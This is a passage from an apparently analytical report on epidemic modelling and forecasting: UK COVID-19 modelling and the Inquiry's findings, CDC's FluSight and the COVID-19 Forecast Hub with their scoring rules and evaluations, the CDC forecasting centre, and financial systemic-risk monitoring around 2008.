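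Preparation fell short mainly on policy. Ferguson writes that earlier British planning "never anticipated" using social restrictions for months to suppress a pandemic until vaccines arrived. Planners had looked at limited measures that would flatten the peak while life continued as normally as possible. SPI-M-O kept to that framing in its *Consensus view on the impact of possible interventions to delay the spread* (2020), dated 3 February, which covered how to delay an epidemic.

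The framing affected the timing of advice. Restrictions meant to mitigate an epidemic work best if they begin a month or so before the peak, so there is a case for waiting, whereas every day of waiting makes suppression harder. On 25 February Ferguson's team gave SAGE a paper whose harsher scenarios might have pushed R below 1. The paper warned that measures that were too effective would only postpone the epidemic, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, worried that a postponed wave would arrive in winter. SAGE then asked for more work on flattening the peak. By then China had shown that suppression was possible, and Ferguson says he was already persuaded that it could work, but not that Britain could sustain it.

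*Report 9* probably changed policy less than its fame suggests. Ferguson believes the government had in effect decided the day before the report, after ministers saw slides from his team comparing the two strategies. Officials were also moving towards stricter measures because of the hospital data and the health service's answer on 13 March. Modelling contributed to all of this, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the news from Italy.

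### A new model for routine use

CovidSim was useful for comparing policies but too slow for following an epidemic from day to day. To fit a model to data, researchers run it many times with different settings and keep the settings that best match what has happened. A program that simulates tens of millions of people takes too long to run that many times.

In February the Imperial team began building SirCovid, which counts how many people are susceptible, infected, in hospital, recovered or dead, without following individuals. It treats restrictions only as a change in the average rate of contact. From 16 April the team used it to estimate R and make short-term projections. By the end of the year, researchers were refitting it every week to data on deaths, hospital admissions, blood tests and surveys of infection in the general population.

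According to the UK government, from about May 2020 the committee also combined estimates from at least three models, and often more than ten, into a single range for R. These estimates described transmission two to three weeks earlier, because infected people take time to fall ill and reach hospital.

Within about three months of the first SAGE meeting, Britain had a suitable model, and its data were improving fast. The epidemic was still hard to predict. In July 2021, with far more data available, Ferguson said in a television interview that 100,000 cases a day were "almost inevitable", but cases fell for the next two weeks.

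### The University of Washington's curve

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington produced some of the most widely quoted early projections in the United States. The institute had compiled health statistics for years, but its researchers built their COVID-19 model in March 2020. On 26 March they projected about 81,000 American deaths (range 38,000 to 162,000) over the following four months, assuming that social distancing continued.

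Their first model fitted an S-shaped curve to the total number of deaths in each state and did not represent people infecting each other. The curve's general shape came from places where the epidemic was further advanced, which at first meant only Wuhan. Because the curve was symmetrical, projected daily deaths had to fall as quickly as they had risen. In many places daily deaths fell much more slowly, and American restrictions were looser than Wuhan's.

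On 8 April the institute lowered its projection to about 60,000 deaths by 4 August. The United States passed that total before the end of April. On 4 May the researchers added a component that did represent transmission and raised the projection to about 134,000. More than 150,000 deaths had been reported by 4 August.

Part of this error arose because the early projections assumed that states would keep their restrictions, and many relaxed them. That does not explain the errors in predictions for the next day. The statisticians Roman Marchant, Sally Cripps and colleagues compared the institute's early next-day forecasts of deaths in each state with the actual numbers. The actual number fell outside the 95 per cent range as much as 70 per cent of the time, when a calibrated forecast would miss about 5 per cent of the time. Hospital managers who relied on those ranges would have been far too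 confident.

The institute's reputation came from other work, and its new method had no track record. In April, other American researchers began pooling forecasts from many groups, which made it possible to compare the forecasts on the same terms.

### Criticisms of the British modelling

Many programmers criticised CovidSim's code. Ferguson concedes that it was "relatively monolithic", which makes a program hard for others to check. Outsiders also could not inspect the code when *Report 9* appeared. Engineers from Microsoft and the software platform GitHub helped to restructure it, and the team published it in April. Other groups then reproduced the results.

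A program can reproduce its results even if its assumptions are wrong. A better defence of the model is that the London School reached very similar conclusions with a simpler one, and that the figure of 500,000 deaths can be calculated by multiplication alone. The state of the code was therefore a good reason to doubt fine comparisons between policies, such as the exact benefit of closing schools, but a weak reason to doubt that hospitals would be overwhelmed. Ferguson's group had versions of this code for about 15 years before the pandemic, and could have tidied and published it at any time in that period.

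Another criticism concerns the label "reasonable worst case", a standard term in British emergency planning. Officials adopted the 1 per cent fatality ratio as part of such a scenario, but Ferguson considered it the most likely value. SAGE's minutes for 3 March recorded that the real figures would probably be lower than the worst case, and he suspects that the label led people in government to expect something milder. This is plausible, but he admits that he did not know how officials understood the number. Hallett gives the label less weight as an excuse. All four UK governments knew that up to 80 per cent of people could catch the virus in that scenario, with great loss of life, as Dunton (2025) reports in *Covid Inquiry*.

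Britain used many modelling groups by European standards, although critics have also said it relied on too few. In the Netherlands, a single institution did the modelling for the government. The stronger criticism is that the British groups were not fully independent. They shared data and attended the same meetings, and every modeller on SAGE also belonged to the modelling committee whose work SAGE was reviewing. Modellers did disagree, even within Imperial. Riley argued for suppression in a paper that reached the modelling committee on 11 March, but SAGE did not consider it until 16 March.

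More modellers would not necessarily have helped Britain. Ferguson points out that Denmark, Norway, Finland and the Netherlands gave more of the modelling to their public health agencies than Britain did, and had substantially fewer deaths per person. These countries differed from Britain in many other ways, so the comparison proves little about modelling, but it counts against the idea that Britain's main problem was a shortage of analysis. Ferguson also found that Public Health England contributed less modelling in 2020 than its predecessor had in 2009, so part of the country's standing capacity had weakened between pandemics.

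### The Inquiry's findings

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its conclusions about political decisions on 20 November 2025. Its chair, Heather Hallett, summarised the response of the four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month. In its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the Inquiry praises SAGE for giving good advice at great speed, but finds that the lack of clear government objectives made the advice less useful. It also finds that weak surveillance and limited testing hid the spread of the virus, and recommends recruiting SAGE's experts openly.

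In the finding that drew most attention, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) cites modelling showing that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March, a week earlier than the actual one, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48 per cent. The Inquiry also found that if the government had introduced its voluntary restrictions before 16 March, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

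GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as established fact. They have a point about the wording. The 23,000 figure comes from a scenario that nobody can check against real outcomes, because England did not lock down on 16 March. Ferguson's team produced the figure, so it is not an independent check on the team's advice. His statement also applies the 48 per cent to a longer period, ending in November 2020, without explaining the difference.

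The direction of the result is much harder to dispute. If infections double every four days, locking down a week earlier means starting the lockdown with about 70 per cent fewer infections. The real reduction would have been smaller if the voluntary measures of 16 March had already slowed the epidemic, and the model has to estimate how much they slowed it. A smaller first wave would also have left fewer people immune in the autumn, so some of the 23,000 might have died later in the year, after the Inquiry's count stops.

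## From influenza forecasting challenges to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The American researchers who began pooling COVID-19 forecasts in April 2020 already had experience forecasting influenza. Since 2013 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had run a yearly contest, now called FluSight, in which outside teams forecast the influenza season and CDC later scored their forecasts. One of those teams founded the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in March 2020 and used much the same procedure. The Hub took over people and routines from the influenza contest within weeks, but it could not reuse the influenza data for a new disease.

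### Seven seasons of practice

Nine teams entered CDC's first contest, for the winter of 2013–14, and by 2017–18 there were 22. Teams submitted new forecasts every week from about early November to mid-May. They forecast the percentage of visits to a network of doctors and clinics that were for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. About 2,200 of these providers report each week, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019), and the records go back to 1997–98.

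For the season as a whole, teams forecast the week it would begin, the week it would peak and how high the peak would be. CDC defined these targets precisely. For example, a season began when the percentage reached a level calculated from quiet weeks in the previous three seasons and stayed above it for at least two more weeks. Teams also forecast the percentage one to four weeks beyond the latest data. Because those data arrived late, "one week ahead" meant the week that had just ended and "two weeks ahead" meant the current week, so only the three- and four-week forecasts were for future weeks.

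Each team had to spread its probability over the possible outcomes. It might give a 10 per cent chance to a peak in the first week of January, 70 per cent to the second and 20 per cent to the third. After the season, CDC looked up the probability that the team had given to the true outcome, or to values very close to it. It then averaged the logarithms of these probabilities and converted the result back to a scale from 0 to 1:

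score = exp(average of ln p)

If a team gives the true outcome a 50 per cent chance in one forecast and a 2 per cent chance in another, its score is the geometric mean, √(0.50 × 0.02), or 0.10, rather than the ordinary average of 0.26. Giving the true outcome a very low probability therefore lowers the score sharply. FluSight's organisers call this score "skill", but hurricane forecasters use that word for a comparison with a baseline. The organisers make that comparison separately, using a forecast built from the average of past seasons.

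The table gives the best score that any team achieved on each national and regional target in three seasons.

| Target | 2015–16 | 2016–17 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of season | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Week of peak | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Height of peak | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| One week ahead | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Two weeks ahead | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Three weeks ahead | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
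| Four weeks ahead | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The scores fall as forecasts reach further ahead, and they vary a great deal between seasons. The 2015–16 results alone suggested that forecasters could predict the next few weeks very well but had little idea when a season would start. With two more seasons of results, forecasters appeared able to predict the start of a season, and their predictions for the next few weeks looked less accurate than they had in 2015–16.

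Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group had the best overall score four seasons in a row, from 2014–15 to 2017–18, which is unlikely to be luck. Lutz and colleagues also report that ensembles consistently did better than individual models and than forecasts from historical patterns alone. Some of these ensembles came from the teams, and one was a plain average of all the teams' submissions.

Even with willing participants and no emergency, the organisers took two seasons to establish a stable scoring rule and an open archive. They judged the first season without a numerical score, introduced the logarithmic score in the second and revised it before the third. From that third season, 2015–16, CDC also posted the forecasts online as they came in.

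In their December 2019 review, Lutz and colleagues warned that a pandemic might differ so much from an ordinary flu season that accuracy in one would not predict accuracy in the other. They expected FluSight to help in a pandemic mainly because it had created a network of experienced forecasters.

### What the COVID-19 hub reused

The Reich Lab, a group of statisticians at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had worked with CDC on FluSight since 2015. In September 2019 CDC chose it as one of two national centres for influenza forecasting. CDC's *About Flu Forecasting* names Carnegie Mellon as the other university funded that year. The lab founded the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in March 2020. It began collecting forecasts on 13 April, and two weeks later CDC was publishing a combined forecast.

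| Part of the system | Carried over from FluSight | New in the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| People | The Reich Lab, CDC staff and some forecasting teams | Most of the forecasting teams |
| File format | One compulsory format for probabilities | Ranges of values in place of a probability for each outcome |
| Scoring | Scoring the stated uncertainty as well as the central estimate | The weighted interval score |
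| Ensemble | Combining every eligible forecast | Weights for past accuracy, from November 2021 |
| Targets | One to four weeks ahead | Deaths, and later cases and hospital admissions |
| Data | None | Death counts compiled by Johns Hopkins University |
| Channel | Weekly forecasts to CDC, which published them | A tracker on the news site FiveThirtyEight |

The hub's organisers changed the influenza challenges' file format and scoring rule. But they already knew that they needed a format, a scoring rule, a weekly deadline and an archive, and they had seen the problems that arose when these were unclear.

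More than 90 groups eventually submitted forecasts, so most were probably new to this kind of exercise. Newcomers could join easily because the hub specified exactly what to submit and when. Some did well, including the management consultancy Oliver Wyman, which entered one of the seven most accurate individual models of deaths.

Britain's modelling committee combined several models without having a earlier forecasting contest to build on, so an ensemble did not require years of FluSight. The American hub was more open because any group could enter and anyone could download and score the forecasts.

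### The weighted interval score

The hub asked each team for a median and 11 ranges, from one with a 10 per cent chance of containing the outcome to one with a 98 per cent chance. The weighted interval score turns all of these into a single number. It starts with the width of each range and adds a penalty if the outcome falls outside. If α is the share of outcomes that a range should miss, which is 0.05 for a 95 per cent range, then:

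interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the range to the outcome

The distance is zero when the outcome falls inside. The multiplier 2/α is 4 for a 50 per cent range and 40 for a 95 per cent range, so it costs more to miss a range that the forecaster called almost certain. The full score is a weighted average of the interval scores and the error of the median:

weighted interval score = [½ × |outcome − median| + sum of (α/2 × interval score)] / (number of ranges + ½)

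Lower scores are better. Take two invented forecasts of next week's deaths in one state, each with a median of 100 and only two ranges. A cautious forecaster gives a 50 per cent range of 80 to 120 and a 95 per cent range of 50 to 170. Suppose 140 people die. The calculation is:

50 per cent range: 40 + 4 × 20 = 120

95 per cent range: 120 + 0 = 120

score: (½ × 40 + 0.25 × 120 + 0.025 × 120) / 2.5 = 21.2

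A bolder forecaster with the same median gives ranges of 95 to 105 and 85 to 115, and receives a worse score of 33.3 by the same calculation. If exactly 100 people die, the bold forecaster scores 1.3 and the cautious one 5.2. Narrow ranges therefore improve a forecaster's score only when the forecast is accurate enough.

The score is in the same unit as the forecast, in this case deaths. If a forecast gives only a median, the score equals the absolute error.

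### Eighteen months of death forecasts

Cramer and colleagues (2022) provide the fullest evaluation of the hub's forecasts in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. They scored forecasts of weekly deaths in the states, several territories and the country as a whole from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Of the many models in the archive, 27 had submitted regularly enough to include alongside the ensemble.

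The baseline model repeated the latest week's deaths and based its ranges on past week-to-week changes. Each model's relative score was its own score divided by the baseline's, adjusted for how difficult its forecasts were. A relative score below 1 means that the model beat the baseline.

| Forecast | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside the 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
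| University of Massachusetts model (MechBayes) | 0.63 | 93% |
| University of Washington model (IHME-SEIR) | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Least accurate model | 3.17 | 87% |

The ensemble's error was 39 per cent smaller than the baseline's. Seventeen individual models also beat the baseline, though three did so by 2 per cent or less. The University of Washington's institute, whose first curve had done badly in the spring of 2020, now had a model with useful central estimates, but its ranges were still far too narrow.

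The ensemble was only slightly better than the best individual model, but using it meant that nobody had to guess in April 2020 which model would turn out best. Every model beat all the others in some weeks and places, and some swung between the top and bottom of the rankings. The ensemble produced the best forecast less often than any other model, yet it finished in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location.

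Forecasts were less accurate further ahead, with errors about 76 per cent larger at four weeks than at one. Two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at that distance were roughly three to four times those at one week. Most of the increase came from failing to allow for a new rise in deaths.

Shorter-range forecasts had the same weakness whenever the trend changed. The models usually forecast too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking. In the Florida and North Dakota waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, the ensemble's 95 per cent ranges contained the outcome less than 80 per cent of the time. Its worst four-week forecasts were for the start of December 2020, during a winter surge, when 15 of the 26 other models did better.

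It would be unfair to judge forecasters only on weeks with surges. A model that predicted a surge every week would look excellent on those weeks and be useless for the rest of the year. But a good average across the year can hide failures during surges, when hospitals most need warning.

Deaths were also easier to forecast than cases. People who die of COVID-19 usually die weeks after infection, so a rise in cases gave advance notice of a rise in deaths, and 24 of the 28 forecasts in the evaluation used case counts. There is no equally good early signal for cases, so the hub's results for deaths are weak evidence that it could have warned of a new wave.

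### A less favourable evaluation

Many of the people who wrote the 2022 evaluation had also supplied forecasts, and the university that ran the hub had entered one of the best models. The public archive made an outside check possible. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) examined 22 individual models' four-week-ahead forecasts of deaths in 2021 and concluded that most did worse than a naive baseline much like the one above.

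Part of the disagreement comes from how the analysis selected and scored forecasts. It included only the 1,572 state-week combinations for which every model had made a forecast, so that the models could be compared directly. It measured the accuracy of the central estimates by dividing actual deaths by forecast deaths and averaging these ratios over the year. The baseline was more accurate than 17 of the 22 models on this measure.

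This measure makes the baseline look more accurate than it is. A forecast that repeats old numbers will be too low while deaths rise and too high while they fall, and over a whole year these errors tend to cancel. That doesn't help a hospital manager who orders too few supplies in November and too many in February. Colonna and colleagues also measured how widely the ratios varied, and they describe the baseline as relatively imprecise by that measure.

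Colonna and colleagues' results on uncertainty are harder to dismiss. They tested each model's calibration, and 16 of the 22 failed. Most teams had been overconfident. The test assumes that one week's error is independent of the next week's, which is doubtful in an epidemic, so it may have rejected some models too readily. But Cramer and colleagues found the same overconfidence with a different method. The model the press mentioned most was among the best on central estimates but in the bottom third when Colonna and colleagues scored its stated uncertainty.

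Both evaluations found that the hub's ensemble performed well. Colonna and colleagues still rejected its ranges as badly calibrated in 12 of 49 states. Their own ensemble, which gave more weight to models that had performed well, passed in all of them. They could set those weights using the full year's results, which the hub did not have while it was forecasting.

Officials who followed a single model in 2021 therefore had a good chance of picking one that was no more accurate than assuming last week's figures would repeat, or one that understated the uncertainty. Using the ensemble instead protected officials from the worst of both errors.

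### Influenza-like illness stops tracking influenza

During the pandemic, the percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, which FluSight's teams had forecast for seven seasons, no longer tracked influenza. Doctors can record influenza-like illness without testing for a virus, and COVID-19 also causes fever and coughing. People also changed when and why they went to a doctor. These changes made more than 20 years of records a poor guide for forecasting the percentage.

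Influenza then almost disappeared, leaving too little of the disease for stable forecasts, so CDC issued none in 2020–21. When FluSight resumed in 2021–22, it had a new target, hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. FluSight had tried forecasting admissions since 2017–18 with data from a smaller surveillance network. The new data came from a national reporting system that the government had set up during the pandemic, and hospitals had to report influenza to it from February 2022.

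FluSight also adopted the weighted interval score. Influenza forecasters had supplied routines for the COVID-19 hub, and within two years they were using data and a scoring rule from the pandemic response. But the new admissions figures had almost no history, so forecasters lost most of their training data from past seasons.

### Whether the forecasts changed decisions

Before the pandemic, CDC staff used FluSight forecasts in weekly summaries for the agency's leaders and in messages to the public about the timing of the flu season. They also discussed the results with state and local officials on monthly calls. From April 2020, CDC included the COVID-19 ensemble forecast in its official communications.

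It is much harder to find a decision that the forecasts changed. Lutz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no quantitative data existed on how people used the forecasts. Cramer and colleagues list staffing, school closures and the distribution of medical supplies as decisions that forecasts can inform, but they measured accuracy and did not trace any of these decisions. To show an effect, a researcher would need records of what hospitals or health departments planned before seeing a forecast and what they did afterwards, or a comparison with similar places that did not receive one.

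The effect was probably modest. While a trend continues, managers can estimate next week's numbers fairly well from last week's. Forecasts would add most when the trend is about to turn, but they were least reliable then. FluSight also did not specify how accurate a forecast had to be to act on, and it had no equivalent of a hurricane warning.

The forecasts could still have been useful for planning around a bad case. A hospital can decide how many extra beds to prepare from a trustworthy range of admissions, without knowing the exact number, and the ensemble's ranges were better than those of most individual models. A hospital could have used them to set a threshold for action, such as opening another ward whenever the forecast chance of exceeding capacity reached one in four.

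### The hubs since the pandemic

Of the 28 influenza models CDC evaluated in 2023–24, only one, from the University of Massachusetts, beat the FluSight ensemble, and nine did worse than the baseline. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* also reports that the ensemble's 50 per cent range missed both the rise in admissions in November and the fall in January. Ten years of practice had not solved the problem of predicting such turning points. According to *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, statistical models generally did best when the target was influenza-like illness, but no type of model has consistently led since the target changed to hospital admissions.

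CDC also publishes an outlook each August for the coming winter. For 2025–26 it expected the combined peak of hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) to be within 20 per cent of the previous winter's. The peak was 16.6 admissions per 100,000 people, 15 per cent below the previous winter's 19.5 and therefore within the expected range.

The forecasts for individual diseases were less successful. CDC had expected a COVID-19 peak similar to or higher than the previous winter's 4.2 per 100,000, but its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* acknowledges that the peak was 2.0, less than half that. In December, only weeks before the peak, CDC had again said it expected one similar to the previous winter's. The agency counts its RSV forecast as a success, but the published peaks, 3.0 and 3.9, differ by 23 per cent, just outside the range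 it had set.

By November 2026 FluSight was combining 46 forecasts from 36 groups. Using data available on 11 November, the ensemble forecast between 8,300 and 34,400 influenza admissions for the week ending 28 November, according to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026). The top of that range is about four times the bottom. Such a wide range is justified at the start of a season, when forecasters can know little, but a hospital would need very different plans for the two ends.

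The COVID-19 hub is still running, but with fewer participants. In October 2026 it combined 13 forecasts of hospital admissions from 12 groups, but only four forecasts of emergency department visits, a target it had added in February. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) cautions that individual models can beat an ensemble, especially one with few members. There is now a separate RSV Forecast Hub, which describes a common format for hospital forecasts in all three hubs and a planned common deadline on Wednesday nights. A team that forecasts one disease can therefore easily add another.

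All three depend on figures reported by hospitals, and reporting has been unreliable. The government suspended compulsory reporting from about the end of April to the end of October 2024, which left a gap in the records. In 30 states, including California, Texas, Florida and New York, fewer than 80 per cent of hospitals had reported completely for the latest week of data used in the influenza forecast of November 2026.

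### The CDC forecasting centre and the staff cuts

During the pandemic, CDC relied on a university laboratory to run its main forecasting project. In April 2022 it opened its own Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, which it called "the equivalent of the National Weather Service for infectious diseases", as reported in The Verge's *CDC launches new infectious disease forecasting center*. The centre hired disease modellers, and communications specialists to explain their results. It has since taken over coordinating the COVID-19 hub. In 2023 it established *Insight Net*, a network that now has 180 partners in 30 states and builds forecasting tools for state and local health departments.

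The centre addressed gaps in earlier work, since FluSight had been better at producing forecasts than at getting local officials to use them. But it also moved more of the work into a single agency, and in 2025 the Trump administration cut that agency's staff heavily. WHYY's *Upheaval and firings at CDC raise fears about disease outbreak response* reports that outbreak modellers were among those who lost their jobs in February. A further round of layoffs in October included outbreak forecasters, according to Goodman's CNN report *‘The damage is beyond repair’*. Newser's *Administration Lays Off 1K at CDC, Including Measles Teams* lists the forecasting centre among those that lost most or all of their senior staff.

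About 1,300 people at CDC received layoff notices in October, but the health department withdrew many of them within days, leaving about 600, and a federal judge then temporarily halted the layoffs, according to Scientific American's *CDC Cuts Threaten Public Health Nationwide, Fired Employees Say* (2025). The department described the people it had laid off as nonessential. It is unclear how many of the centre's senior staff returned. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reported that a year later CDC as a whole was still slow to refill its posts after cutting 30 per cent of its workforce.

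The forecasts continued after the cuts. In November 2026 the centre was still entering its own model in FluSight, and more groups were taking part than in 2023–24. Universities and companies do most of the modelling, so the hubs can keep publishing even when CDC loses people. Outside teams cannot as easily replace the staff who chase missing hospital data, explain a forecast to a state official or decide what to forecast when an unfamiliar disease appears. CDC rarely needs that last ability in a routine influenza season, so the hubs' steady output is poor evidence that CDC still has it.

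CDC has continued to pay for outside work. In May 2026 it invited applications for a research network on influenza modelling and forecasting, with $16.6 million for about seven awards. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would merge the forecasting centre's funding into a larger programme for modernising public health data. CDC's *FY 2027 CJ Detail Table* shows the combined programme growing from $215 million to $280 million but gives no separate figure for forecasting.

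## Monitoring of financial systemic risk before and after 2008

Systemic risk is the danger that trouble at one financial firm will spread until the financial system can no longer lend, process payments or do its other basic work. Governments had supervised banks for decades before the crisis of 2007–09 and had plenty of standing capacity, but they used most of it to watch individual banks. Much of the danger was growing outside the banks and in the links between firms. In early 2009 American officials improvised a test of the largest banks in about three months, and it worked. American and foreign officials then built permanent systems for spotting the next crisis, and these faced serious trials in March 2020 and March 2023.

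### How one failure spreads

A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of assets and $96 billion of debts. The $4 billion difference is its capital, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. If the bank has lent $5 billion to a firm that fails and repays only 40 per cent, the bank loses $3 billion and has $1 billion of capital left.

The failed firm also owned mortgage bonds, which its creditors now sell in a hurry. If the bank holds $20 billion of similar bonds and their price drops by 5 per cent, it loses its remaining $1 billion of capital. The bank's lenders cannot see exactly how much it has lost, so each has a reason to withdraw money before the others. To repay them, the bank has to sell more bonds, which pushes prices down further and hurts other firms. Such a panic can bring down even a sound bank, because banks make long-term loans with money that their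 lenders can reclaim at once.

To anticipate such a chain, regulators need to know who owes what to whom, which firms hold the same assets, and who could demand their money back at short notice.

### What the authorities could see before 2008

American examiners inspected banks and collected detailed accounts from them every quarter. The Federal Reserve tracked borrowing and lending across the economy. Several other central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published regular reports on financial stability.

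These sources recorded part of the housing boom. Eichner, Kohn and Palumbo (2010), in *Financial Statistics for the United States and the Crisis*, looked back at the national statistics and found a shift without precedent since the Second World War. In 2005 dollars, American households lent the rest of the economy a net $199 billion a year in the 1980s and 1990s, but borrowed a net $189 billion a year from 2000 to 2007, while foreigners lent the country $594 billion a year. The figures were public, but they were consistent with harmless explanations as well as alarming ones.

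The totals also did not show how risky the new mortgages were. Subprime mortgages went to borrowers with weak credit, and more than three-quarters of those issued from 2003 to 2007 had a low interest rate for two or three years and a higher one afterwards. Borrowers could avoid the increase by refinancing, but only while house prices kept rising. From 2005 the typical subprime buyer borrowed the full price of the house. Companies sold detailed data on individual loans, mainly to help lenders find customers. Eichner and colleagues think these data were the best, and possibly the only, way to see lending standards fall after 2004.

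Regulators knew even less about short-term borrowing outside ordinary banks. Much of it took the form of repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a borrower sells a security and promises to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. Securities firms reported their repo borrowing minus their repo lending. This net figure is sensible in calm times, but the gross amount matters in a panic because each lender can pull out separately. By one estimate, the gross American market was about $10 trillion at the end of 2007, more than seven times the net figure in the official statistics.

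Officials had noticed the growth of unusual mortgages, but most believed that banks had sold the risk to investors who could bear it. The IMF wrote in April 2006 that spreading credit risk among investors had made the financial system more resilient. Few people had traced who finally held the risk. According to the *2012 Annual Report* (2012) of the Office of Financial Research, which Congress created after the crisis, international supervisors noted in 2005 that complex credit products could concentrate losses in a few institutions. They were reassured, however, that regulators, rating agencies and market participants were watching those firms. By then AIG, the largest American insurer, had taken on a large exposure to mortgages.

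Donald Kohn was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve when he and his colleagues wrote their account, so he had some reason to blame the statistics rather than the people reading them. They concede that better data would not have averted the crisis unless policymakers and bankers had also acted forcefully. The belief that risk had left the banks reflected poor judgement as well as missing data, because officials relied on it without checking it.

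### Lehman Brothers

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* counts 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries and more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, which are agreements whose value depends on the price of something else. The number of subsidiaries varies widely with the definition. Lehman itself counted over 1,200, while Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017) gives a figure as high as 8,000.

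Lehman owed money to bondholders, other banks, hedge funds and many ordinary companies. One creditor was the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that savers treated much like a bank account. It held $785 million of Lehman's debt, a little over 1 per cent of its assets, and announced the day after the bankruptcy that its shares were worth less than the $1 each that investors expected. Investors rushed to withdraw money from similar funds, and within days the government had to guarantee those funds.

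Other firms struggled to work out what Lehman owed them. Different departments of the same bank often recorded the same customer under different names and codes. Money and Banking illustrates the problem with Morgan Stanley, which had about 3,500 subsidiaries. If each had dealt with each of 8,000 Lehman subsidiaries, Morgan Stanley's staff would have had to add up this many relationships:

3,500 × 8,000 = 28,000,000

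The real number must have been far smaller, but nobody could find it by searching for one name. According to Liberty Street Economics (2014), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Lehman and its trading partners were sometimes unsure which subsidiary owed the money. This mattered because three of Lehman's derivatives subsidiaries repaid their creditors in full, while many creditors of others took heavy losses.

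Missing data on credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults, fed the panic after Lehman failed. Some commentators feared that firms that had sold swaps on Lehman owed as much as $400 billion, and for five weeks investors were wary of almost any firm that might have owed money on them. When the firms settled most of these contracts on 21 October, the net payments came to about $5.2 billion, because many had bought swaps as well as sold them.

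Creditors took much longer to learn what they would get back. Denison, Fleming and Sarkar (2019), in *Creditor Recovery in Lehman's Bankruptcy*, report that bond prices implied a recovery of about 30 per cent for senior creditors on the day of the bankruptcy and 9 per cent a month later. Two and a half years after the filing, the administrators estimated 16 per cent for creditors of the parent company. After ten years, outside creditors had received almost $94 billion, or about 31 per cent, according to Liberty Street Economics. The first market estimate was close to the final result partly by luck, since payouts improved mainly because Lehman's assets gained value as the economy recovered.

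Some of the delay was avoidable. Lehman's managers decided in August against hiring bankruptcy lawyers, and hired them only five days before the filing. Fleming and Sarkar cite an estimate that the abrupt filing destroyed as much as $75 billion of value, but they also note an argument that the losses on derivatives were much smaller. Better records would have helped other firms show that they could survive Lehman's failure, though they would not have made Lehman solvent.

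### The bank stress test of 2009

By early 2009 investors doubted whether several of the largest American banks could survive the recession. The government had already put large sums into them, but outsiders could not tell how much more they would need. On 10 February the Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, announced that regulators would examine the largest banks together and make sure that each had enough capital for a deeper downturn. Such a stress test estimates how much money a bank would lose under assumed economic conditions, which need not be the conditions regulators expect.

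The test covered the 19 bank holding companies with more than $100 billion of assets, which together held about two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system. On 25 February regulators published two scenarios for 2009 and 2010. In the harsher one, unemployment averaged 8.9 per cent in the first year and 10.3 per cent in the second, and house prices fell by 22 per cent and then by another 7 per cent. Each bank estimated its losses and income under both scenarios. More than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts then compared the answers across banks, challenged those that looked too optimistic, and produced their own estimates. They used a calculation that was simple in outline:

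shortfall = capital required at the end − (capital at the start + income − losses)

A bank that starts with $50 billion, earns $20 billion and loses $45 billion ends with $25 billion. If it must have $30 billion, its shortfall is $5 billion.

Regulators explained their methods on 24 April and published results for each bank on 7 May, 86 days after Geithner's announcement. In the harsher scenario, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years. Ten of them had needed another $185 billion of capital at the end of 2008. Asset sales, other transactions and early 2009 earnings had since covered $110 billion of that, leaving a shortfall of $75 billion, including $34 billion at Bank of America.

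Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley sold new shares to investors the next day. By November, nine of the ten banks had filled their gaps without new government capital, and only GMAC, a car-loan company, needed more help from the Treasury. Researchers at the New York Fed later found that investors had mostly guessed which banks would fall short but had not known by how much, so the published figures gave them new information.

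The test was not the only cause of the recovery. American share prices had started rising in early March, two months before the results were published, and the Federal Reserve was supporting credit markets in many other ways. The test's more adverse scenario was also not especially severe. Unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, worse than the scenario assumed, although it stayed below the assumed level in 2010. But banks raised money quickly after the results were published, which is good evidence that the results were credible.

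Officials had improvised the common scenarios, the comparison across banks and the decision to publish, but much of the rest was already in place. Supervisors worked inside the banks, knew their loans and could legally demand confidential data. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had come under the Federal Reserve's supervision only in September 2008, so the same exercise would have been much harder a year earlier. The Treasury had also promised to cover any capital shortfall that private investors would not, using the $700 billion fund that Congress had authorised in October 2008. Regulators could therefore publish bad news about a bank without leaving it to fail.

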